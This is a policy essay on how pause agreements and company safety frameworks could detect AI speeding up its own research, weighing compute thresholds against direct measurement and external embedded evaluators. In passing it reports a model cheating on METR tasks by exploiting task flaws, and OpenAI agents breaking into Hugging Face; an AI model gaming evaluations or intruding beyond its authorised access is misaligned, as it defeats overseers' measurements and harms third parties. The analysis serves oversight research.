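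The numerical test did not require AI to be the cause of the growth. In principle, a company could have crossed the threshold by buying chips, but only if training compute grew about 120-fold in a year while everything else continued as before. In practice, crossing it would have taken much faster software progress, whether people or AI produced it. If training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, software would have had to improve about 240-fold in a year instead of the usual 8.4-fold, roughly 2.6 times the normal pace on a log scale.

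Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times since. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and one for dramatic acceleration, and kept the figure of 1,000 for the second. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not crossed the lower threshold. But according to its version history, ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

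The complete rewrite later that month described the acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either twice the progress in capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first. This sets a higher bar, because doubling research labour usually produces less than twice the progress.

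The July version defines the acceleration threshold most carefully. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. These two baselines replace the 2018 to 2024 baseline. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

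Anthropic's new example of a doubled pace uses much smaller numbers. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows 9-fold a year, or 81-fold at twice the pace. "Two years in one" meant 1,000-fold growth in the 2024 policy and could mean 81-fold growth in the 2026 policy. Most of the difference comes from improvements after pre-training, which the new example leaves out.

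METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic from 15 to 29 points a year on the company's index. If that index has about the same slope as Epoch's, these rates correspond to roughly 10-fold and almost 90-fold annual growth in effective compute. The pace nearly doubled, and the new rate would pass the 81-fold mark but fall far short of 1,000-fold. The conversion is rough, and the 2024 figure was for the world's best model, not one company's. Even so, a trigger fixed at 1,000-fold could easily have missed an acceleration that a trigger based on the ratio would have caught.

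The July version also addresses the case in which ideas become harder to find and AI's help only keeps the overall pace of research constant. Anthropic would not treat this as crossing the threshold, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. This is reasonable for a company looking for runaway progress, but a pause meant to begin when AI measurably speeds up research would miss the onset of that speedup under this rule. Anthropic writes that it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

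Anthropic declared in its stock market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it relied partly on expected future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both can be true because the assessment concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's direction. Counting expected progress allows an earlier warning, but outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement.

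Crossing the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause. Under its 2026 policy, the company promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if its competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards for safety and security.

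### A trigger based on software progress

Tom Davidson had proposed a different measure in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (March 2025), which he presented as a rough research note. He considered AI very dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the compute needed for a given capability had been halving every 12 months, it would then halve every four, so after a year the company would need an eighth of the compute rather than half. He thought a threefold speedup would probably require AI that could automate more than 75% of AI research tasks.

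He wanted companies to stop before they reached that point, so he proposed that they pause at a measured doubling unless they had strong protections. These would include security good enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model, and a third party that had to approve major decisions.

| | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Davidson, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | Growth in effective compute of the world's best model | Progress in overall capabilities | One company's software progress |
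| Baseline | 2018–2024 | Expected and fastest past rates without significant AI help | 2020–23 |
| Required pace | 2 times | 2 times | 3 times is dangerous; pause at 2 |
| Must AI be the cause? | Not in the numerical test | Plausibly, to a substantial degree | Plausibly |

Leaving chips out makes Davidson's trigger easier to interpret, because a company can't set it off by spending more on training runs. It also makes the trigger more sensitive. A company whose training compute kept growing 4.2-fold would cross Anthropic's 2024 threshold only when its software improved about 2.6 times as fast as usual, and by then it would already have passed Davidson's point for a pause.

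Davidson's test for the doubling was three years' worth of progress within 18 months. For the company in his example, this means the compute needed falls eightfold. Forethought recommends measuring progress every two months but judging it over the full 18 months, so that one lucky discovery doesn't cause a false alarm.

The long period also delays detection. If a company's software progress suddenly doubled and stayed at that pace, it would take 18 months to meet the test of three years' progress in 18 months. If the pace tripled, it would take nine. Davidson would shorten the test to one year's progress in six months when AI is highly likely to be the cause. A doubling would then set off the trigger after six months instead of 18, and a tripling after three instead of nine. Surveys of employees and randomised trials, in which some staff work with AI and others without it, would help establish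 whether AI is the cause.

Even a few months may be too long if progress accelerates suddenly, so he added a test of ability. A company would pause if its AI could do enough research tasks by itself, for example five out of a set of ten, to suggest that a tripling might soon follow. A company that believed the test was misleading could pause and run a trial to measure how the model affected the productivity of a few employees.

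### When AI changes the rate

The same acceleration can make an indexed compute limit too loose. Suppose a treaty lowers its limit threefold a year because efficiency has been growing threefold a year. Then AI doubles the pace of research, and efficiency starts to grow ninefold a year. After one year the limit is a third of its original level, but each FLOP yields nine times as much effective compute, so the treaty permits three times as much effective compute as intended. After two years it permits nine times as much as intended.

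The table shows the same calculation for other changes of pace.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Annual efficiency gain | Excess after one year | Excess after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3-fold | None | None |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 times as fast | 9-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 3 times as fast | 27-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |

If algorithms at Anthropic are now improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, as Cotra estimates, the excess after one year would be 5-fold to 9-fold.

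The schedule still does better than a fixed limit, which would be 9 times too high after one year at double pace and 81 times too high after two. The schedule corrects for the progress that people expected, but not for the progress that AI adds. It therefore partly works as a ceiling but is nearly useless as a signal of self-improvement, because the signal is supposed to detect the progress that AI adds.

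A falling threshold would also trigger late. Suppose the parties want to pause before any model can do all of an AI researcher's job, and they know this takes 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run. Training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so they expect to reach that level in 2.8 years and set a falling threshold to match. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress after the first year, the largest run reaches that level after 2.2 years, but the threshold still triggers after 2.8 years, more than six months too late.

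A regulator could measure efficiency growth instead of relying on the schedule, but public data isn't enough to do this. To learn that efficiency is growing 9-fold instead of threefold, the regulator needs the training compute and test scores of the newest models, including those a company hasn't released. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the field.

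Once the regulator has this evidence, it has largely found the acceleration. It could call for a pause immediately instead of lowering a compute limit and waiting for a training run to cross it. A correct index depends on most of the direct measurements of AI research that indexing was supposed to make unnecessary.

A regulator could build the index without access to company secrets by measuring open-weight models, whose developers often publish the number of parameters and training tokens. But the index would track only methods that had already become public. If one company's AI agents were discovering better methods and the company kept them secret, the index would not move until others had copied or rediscovered them.

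### How far the circularity goes

The objection is not quite complete, because using a direct trigger requires identifying what caused an efficiency gain, while indexing a threshold doesn't. If efficiency grows 9-fold because people discovered a better form of reinforcement learning, a direct trigger should not fire, but a ceiling should still fall, since developers can now build more capable models beneath it. Maintaining a ceiling therefore doesn't require answering the hardest question METR faced at Anthropic, which was how much of the speed-up was due to AI. The circularity is worse for a signal, because using one requires separating AI's contribution from everyone else's.

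An index can also turn occasional inspections into a limit that applies before the next run begins, whereas a direct trigger takes effect only after research has sped up. Inspectors could visit a company twice a year, estimate its efficiency and set a compute limit for the next six months, which others could enforce by counting chips and hours. The inspectors would still need the company's internal evidence, but not every day. Forethought suggests a related use of internal forecasts. If a company predicted that a run of 10^28 FLOP would produce AI able to triple its software progress, and that a run of 10^29 FLOP would increase it fivefold, regulators could decide which safeguards to require for each amount of compute.

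### Safety margins and frequent measurement

A safety margin can absorb some of the error between measurements. If the parties set the limit at a tenth of the level they consider dangerous and cut it to a third each year to match normal efficiency growth, the margin lasts about two years after AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, or one year if AI triples it. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer would have lasted 20 months at double the normal pace. If efficiency normally grows tenfold a year and the limit falls at that rate, a tenfold margin lasts one year at double the pace.

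Heim also recommends a buffer, but for gains from techniques applied after pre-training. A single margin would have to cover both kinds of error. If those gains used up a factor of five, a tenfold margin would leave only a factor of two, which would last less than eight months at double pace.

The parties could also lower the limit faster than they expect efficiency to grow. A ninefold annual reduction would keep up if AI doubled the pace of efficiency growth. If it didn't, the limit would be three times too strict after one year and nine times too strict after two, and a signal set this way would produce a false alarm. Either kind of margin leads to fewer missed onsets but more false alarms, and the parties still wouldn't know the true rate any better.

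Measuring more often improves their knowledge, but only up to a point. The next table assumes that a limit falls threefold a year until someone corrects it, and that the pace doubles just after the last measurement. It uses the same relationship between compute and loss as before.

| Time between measurements | Limit too high by | Drop in reducible loss at normal pace | Drop at double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
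| 2 months | 1.2-fold | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 12 months | 3-fold | 5.3% | 10.4% |

Measuring every two months would keep the error in the limit very small if the measurements were exact. But if each one can be off by a percentage point, a two-month drop of 1.8% could come from either pace. After six months, the ranges of measured drops for the two paces no longer overlap, and the limit is still only 1.7 times too high. On these assumptions, checking about every six months with a twofold margin would be a workable way to maintain a ceiling. Averaging several readings would allow shorter intervals if the errors were independent, but it wouldn't correct a fault in the test.

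Indexing a threshold to effective compute works only if inspectors see a company's best methods. A lower measured efficiency means a higher limit on raw compute, so every company has a reason to look inefficient. A company could withhold its newest method during the test and then use it in the next training run. The compute count for that run would be accurate, so checking it would not reveal the withheld method.

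## Does a verifiable proxy beat a direct trigger that cannot be verified?

A company that hides its best method can report its training compute honestly and still stay under a limit that ought to have stopped it. Measuring its research speed directly would reveal this, but only if the company allowed it. Designers of a pause agreement therefore have to choose between training compute, which outsiders can check, and a judgement of research speed, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust, unless the designers can find a way to use both.

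### The case for the proxy

Parties that distrust each other need evidence that doesn't come from the party it might incriminate. Outsiders can detect large clusters, and Ansari adds that compute is "excludable", meaning governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. To enforce a pause, other countries can stop selling chips to a developer that ignores it and cloud companies can close its account, but nobody can take back a training method the developer already knows.

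A compute limit also leaves less to argue about. Suppose two companies agree to pause when AI doubles the pace of research at either of them. One says the other has reached that point, and the other replies that its research sped up because of new chips. Neither can prove its case, and whichever pauses first falls behind. If they had agreed on a limit of 10^27 FLOP instead, they would only have to establish whether a run had passed it.

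Direct measurement has already failed to convince some people at rival companies. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 put the speed-up at less than twofold, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR then reported a doubling but could not publish most of its evidence. *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, reports that the sceptics included people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some criticised the missing data, and others thought that Anthropic's spending on compute explained its progress. They spoke only for themselves, and METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But a company deciding whether to halt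 its own work would raise the same objections, with far more at stake.

### The case for the direct trigger

An accurate measurement of compute is useful only if compute tracks what the trigger is meant to detect. If AI doubles the pace of research while training runs stay the same size, an inspector will truthfully report that nobody has crossed the compute limit. That report could do harm, because governments that trust it may stop looking for other signs of recursive self-improvement.

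False alarms also make a pause harder to sustain, because companies and governments will accept one only while they believe it is justified. If a compute limit triggers a pause and nobody finds any sign that AI is speeding up research, the parties will probably raise the limit, and they may ignore it the next time. A direct trigger provides a reason for the pause and some idea of what would have to change before the pause could end.

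A company's statements about itself can be useful evidence. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own acceleration threshold, and a company that misleads investors risks being sued. However, the warning didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything, and the company might have been slower to issue one that did.

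### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show how the comparison works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI-driven acceleration begins while an agreement is in force. A trigger helps only if it fires and the parties then obey it.

| | Proxy trigger | Direct trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fires if acceleration begins | 50% | 90% |
| Fires if it does not | 40% | 10% |
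| Parties obey when it fires | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of a pause if acceleration begins | 45% | 36% |
| Chance of a needless pause if it does not | 36% | 4% |

Let M be the cost of a missed onset and F the cost of a needless pause, and ignore the cost of a pause that starts for the right reason. The expected costs are

proxy: 0.3 x 0.55 x M + 0.7 x 0.36 x F = 0.165M + 0.252F

direct: 0.3 x 0.64 x M + 0.7 x 0.04 x F = 0.192M + 0.028F

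The proxy catches slightly more onsets than the direct trigger and causes nine times as many needless pauses. The direct trigger is much better at recognising acceleration, but it loses most of that advantage because the parties obey it less than half the time. If M is the harm from a missed onset and F is the harm from a needless pause, the proxy leads to less expected harm when 0.027M is more than 0.224F, so a missed onset has to be more than about 8.3 times as harmful as a needless pause.

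The result is very sensitive to how often the parties obey the direct trigger:

| Parties obey the direct trigger | The proxy wins if a missed onset costs more than |
|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 2.9 needless pauses |
| 30% | 4.3 |
| 40% | 8.3 |
| 45% | 16 |
| 50% or more | The proxy never wins |

If rivals accept direct evidence 50% of the time, the two triggers miss equally many onsets, and the direct trigger causes far fewer needless pauses. With these numbers, raising the acceptance rate from 40% to 50% would therefore be enough to make the direct trigger the better choice.

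The proxy's detection rate matters just as much. If it fell from 50% to 40%, the proxy would fire equally often whether or not acceleration had begun. Its firing would then carry no information, and the direct trigger would again be better at any cost ratio. Given what METR found at Anthropic, 50% looks like a generous estimate for a trigger based on training compute.

The parties could also pause immediately. If the same compute checks let them enforce that pause 90% of the time, its expected cost would be 0.03M + 0.63F. This is lower than the direct trigger's expected cost if a missed onset costs more than about 3.7 times as much as a needless pause. The proxy only beats the direct trigger above a ratio of 8.3, so someone worried enough about a missed onset to prefer the proxy should prefer an immediate pause to either trigger, which is close to MIRI's argument for a ceiling. An immediate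 pause would probably last longer than one started by a false alarm, and so cost more. But if a missed onset costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an immediate pause would have to cost about 2.5 times as much as a false alarm for the proxy to have the lowest expected cost of the three.

### How developers respond to a measure

The example treats the detection rates as fixed, but they would change once companies had a reason to avoid setting off the trigger. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical relationship tends to break down when officials start using it for control.

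US controls on AI chips show how quickly this can happen. From October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it reached set limits on both computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed as fast as its restricted A100 but was legal to sell because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. A year later the government rewrote the rule without the data-exchange limit, and the A800 needed a licence too. Better inspection of the chips would not have helped, because nobody had lied about their specifications.

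A company facing a compute trigger could cheat by hiding a run or labelling it as an experiment, and inspectors might catch it. But it could also legitimately reduce the training compute it needs. A method that halves the compute for a model normally saves money, and under a compute trigger it also postpones the pause. The company therefore has a reason to move researchers from scaling to efficiency and to get more out of distillation and longer reasoning. If it also gave this work to its AI agents, the trigger would be encouraging AI-driven research into better methods, the activity it was meant to detect.

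Data from before an agreement will make the proxy look better than it turns out to be, because they come from years when companies had no reason to avoid large runs.

Companies would try to avoid a direct trigger too. They could credit their progress to new chips, keep their best model out of the tests, or stop surveying their staff. A manager could approve each step of an AI agent's work so that the company could describe the research as led by people. All of these are forms of concealment. The honest way to avoid a direct trigger is to rely less on AI for research, which would serve the purpose of the agreement. A direct trigger therefore fails mainly when companies conceal what they are doing, whereas a compute trigger can fail even if everyone tells the truth, because a company that honestly avoids it may be accelerating as fast as ever.

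### Launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice when they began to limit nuclear weapons. Warheads do the damage, but in 1972 neither side could count the other's. Both could use satellites to count missile silos and see submarines under construction, so the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers.

Each launcher could hold one missile, but a missile could carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The United States put three on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union later put up to ten on each of 308 SS-18 missiles, or as many as 3,080 warheads. Both countries could do this without exceeding SALT I's limit on launchers. The agreement didn't cause the change, since the United States had started deploying these missiles two years earlier. But it didn't limit warheads,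 and once the number of launchers was fixed, adding warheads was the obvious way to increase the firepower of each one.

Later negotiators moved closer to what they cared about. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, set separate limits for missiles with multiple warheads. If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. START I in 1991 limited warheads themselves, mostly by assigning an agreed number to each type of missile. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, inspectors visited bases and counted the warheads on individual missiles. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

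It took almost 40 years to get from counting launchers to counting warheads this way. Then the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. After that, American satellites couldn't see how many warheads each Russian missile carried, but they could still count silos, even though that proxy had been misleading for decades.

### The 150-kiloton limit

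The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is closer to the problem of measuring AI progress, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the right quantity to limit but argued about its value. In the treaty, signed in 1974, they promised not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the yield of Soviet tests from the magnitude of seismic waves measured far away.

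The conversion depended on the rock. Much of the American experience came from Nevada, where the ground weakens seismic waves more than the hard rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does. The same explosion therefore looked bigger in Kazakhstan. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and the difference in rock adds 0.3 to the reading. The estimated yield is then too high by a factor of

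10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5

and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like an illegal one of about 380. The small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield, much as a small error in a model's loss becomes a large error in its effective compute.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists thought the formula was wrong, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. Better data could have narrowed the disagreement much earlier. Under the treaty, the two sides would exchange information about their test sites, including the yields of some past explosions, but only after ratifying it. The United States delayed ratification partly because it considered verification inadequate, and the delay held back data that would have helped to settle the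 dispute.

To get past this, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in August and September 1988. The Americans calculated the yield from the speed at which the spreading shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. A new protocol allowed such measurements for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. It came into force in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet nuclear test.

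Rivals can therefore agree to measure the right thing on each other's territory, but these two took 16 years, during which the weapons changed slowly. They also had the cable, which gave both sides much the same answer, and nobody has an equivalent for AI research. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and still had to rely on judgment to decide how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

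OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already includes a direct trigger for halting development. Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it gives OpenAI a "superhuman research-scientist agent". It also reaches that level if AI produces a generational improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), "sustainably for several months". OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. Read literally, this seems to require only that OpenAI describe the safeguards, not that it have them working.

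A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that both conditions come too late. If "several months" means six, research at five times the 2024 pace would produce two and a half years' worth of progress before the trigger fired, which the post rounds up to about three. If it means three, the figure would be 15 months. Neither figure includes the progress made while the pace was rising to fivefold. The research-scientist condition comes no earlier, since it requires AI that is better than the best people. A company in the position METR described at Anthropic, with progress doubled but AI still unable to do the most important work alone, would meet neither condition.

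The post also objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached the level. In the system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. Biology had two and cybersecurity had three. Yet OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes AI self-improvement among the areas that outsiders evaluate. The criticism weakened in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks, though OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Outside evaluators still don't decide whether the company has to stop.

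OpenAI's trigger is at least partly measurable, because a fivefold acceleration should be much easier to detect than a twofold one. METR's range for Anthropic ran from about 1.3 to 3, which leaves open whether progress had doubled but is well short of a factor of five. However, OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another, so a company could settle those questions after the fact in whichever way suited it. The high bar also makes the trigger late. Anthropic's lower bar of two would be reached sooner but is harder to measure.

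The post also describes an escape clause. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that overall risk had not meaningfully increased. The clause weakens the promise, but it also shows why a company can't make a very strong one without some assurance that its competitors would stop too.

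### A two-month task horizon

The post proposes that AI developers instead halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. The post picks two months because a good researcher might need that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference accepts. It calls the number somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive, but argues that companies need to make some concrete commitment in advance.

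This would be a clear improvement on an undefined "generational improvement", because the measurement would come from outside the company and the limit would be one public number. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, where a model exploits a flaw in a task instead of doing the work. Suppose counting those attempts as successes makes the horizon four times as long as counting them as failures. At the post's doubling time of about three and a half months, the pause would start about seven months earlier if they were counted as successes.

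Someone would also have to build the test. A two-month task is about 340 hours of full-time work, so timing one person on each of 50 such tasks would take about 17,000 hours, or eight to nine years for one person. A team could do this in a few months, but it would have to keep the tasks secret and replace any that leaked.

A task horizon is also a proxy, although a closer one than compute. It measures what a model can do alone and leaves out how much the model helps researchers. The body running the test would also need the company's unreleased models, which raises the problem of access again.

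### Letting compute decide who is inspected

It may be better to use a compute threshold to decide which companies to inspect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny rather than as an end in itself. In a pause agreement, any company above the threshold would have to admit inspectors, who would judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If it was, the parties would pause.

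Errors in the compute threshold would then do less damage. A company that crossed it for ordinary reasons would face an inspection instead of a pause, so the parties could set it low. They could base it on a company's total computing capacity, which would cover companies that do most of their research outside large training runs. Better methods would still let companies do more below the threshold, but a leading company that became more efficient would remain under inspection as long as it kept its chips. The main gap would be small developers that copied the leaders' methods and never reached the threshold.

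To extend the earlier example to this design, again with invented numbers, suppose the threshold catches 95% of the cases that matter, inspectors recognise acceleration 80% of the time and wrongly report it 15% of the time, and the parties obey the inspectors 70% of the time.

| | Proxy trigger | Direct trigger | Compute, then inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause if acceleration begins | 45% | 36% | 53% |
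| Chance of a needless pause if it does not | 36% | 4% | 10% |

The combined design catches more onsets than either trigger alone and causes far fewer needless pauses than the proxy. Pausing immediately is better than the combined design only if a missed onset is more than about five times as bad as a needless pause. For the direct trigger alone, that threshold is 3.7 times.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from the assumption that the parties obey inspectors 70% of the time. If they obeyed inspectors only 40% of the time, the same rate as for the direct trigger, the chance of a pause when acceleration began would be 30%, which is worse than with the direct trigger. They would have to obey inspectors about 47% of the time for the combined design to match the direct trigger. The compute threshold gives inspectors access, but the design works only if rivals believe what the inspectors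 report.

### What the inspectors would need to see

Inspectors could not do this job by testing finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its release. AI-driven research can also begin before release, because a company can put a new model to work on the next one as soon as it is good enough.

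To measure the pace, inspectors would need the same internal data that an indexed threshold requires, including test scores and training compute for unreleased models. To judge the cause, they would need to know how the company divides its chips among training, experiments, AI agents and customers, and how many people it has hired. They would also have to run controlled trials of how much AI helps the staff, and choose their own interviewees.

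Access this deep can expose a company's secrets. Warhead inspectors could avoid the equivalent problem with covers, but an AI inspector can't judge why research has sped up without learning something about how the company does it. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might have helped other developers go faster, and an inspector sent by a rival government would be well placed to pass such secrets on. One solution is for inspectors from a neutral body to keep the evidence and give the parties only a verdict and a range of uncertainty. The rivals would then have to trust the inspectors instead of the company. That is easier, but New START didn't require trust in a third party, because each side sent its own people to count.

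### What embedded evaluators have achieved

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside an AI company, are the nearest thing to such inspectors in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says that some information, such as compute and training information, is too commercially sensitive to publish, and that it will give evaluators deep access to it instead. If that access includes complete compute records, the same evaluators could check the compute proxy and judge the acceleration.

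UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the terms of access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block what they publish. It may ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These are better terms than METR had for its study of acceleration. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, that study started earlier and was separate from the embedded programme.

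OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of what the four organisations will do.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
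| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers during training |

These questions are useful, but they don't cover whether AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. The programme would not show whether the company was close to its own "Critical" level.

The access is also more limited than at Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, and OpenAI will decide on each request for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models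 that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would defeat a trigger that has to detect AI doing research inside the company. Apollo's team will stay for four months, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will also select which employees Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions described in the article come largely from the evaluators' own announcements. Independence is a concern at Anthropic too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators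 has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Even with good access, a small team may have more material than it can review. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' reports were often overconfident, wrong or missing key details. Inspectors looking for an acceleration would have to review far more than the records of one incident.

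A permanent team would at least be faster than a visiting one. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in that time a company progressing at double speed would have made as much progress as it used to make in 22 weeks. Evaluators who stay can update the same measurements every month and notice changes.

Outside evaluators can't start a pause under any of the terms made public so far. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic, and Transluce will give its unredacted report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Rivals that wanted to pause together would also need to receive the evaluators' conclusions and to have agreed beforehand how to respond.
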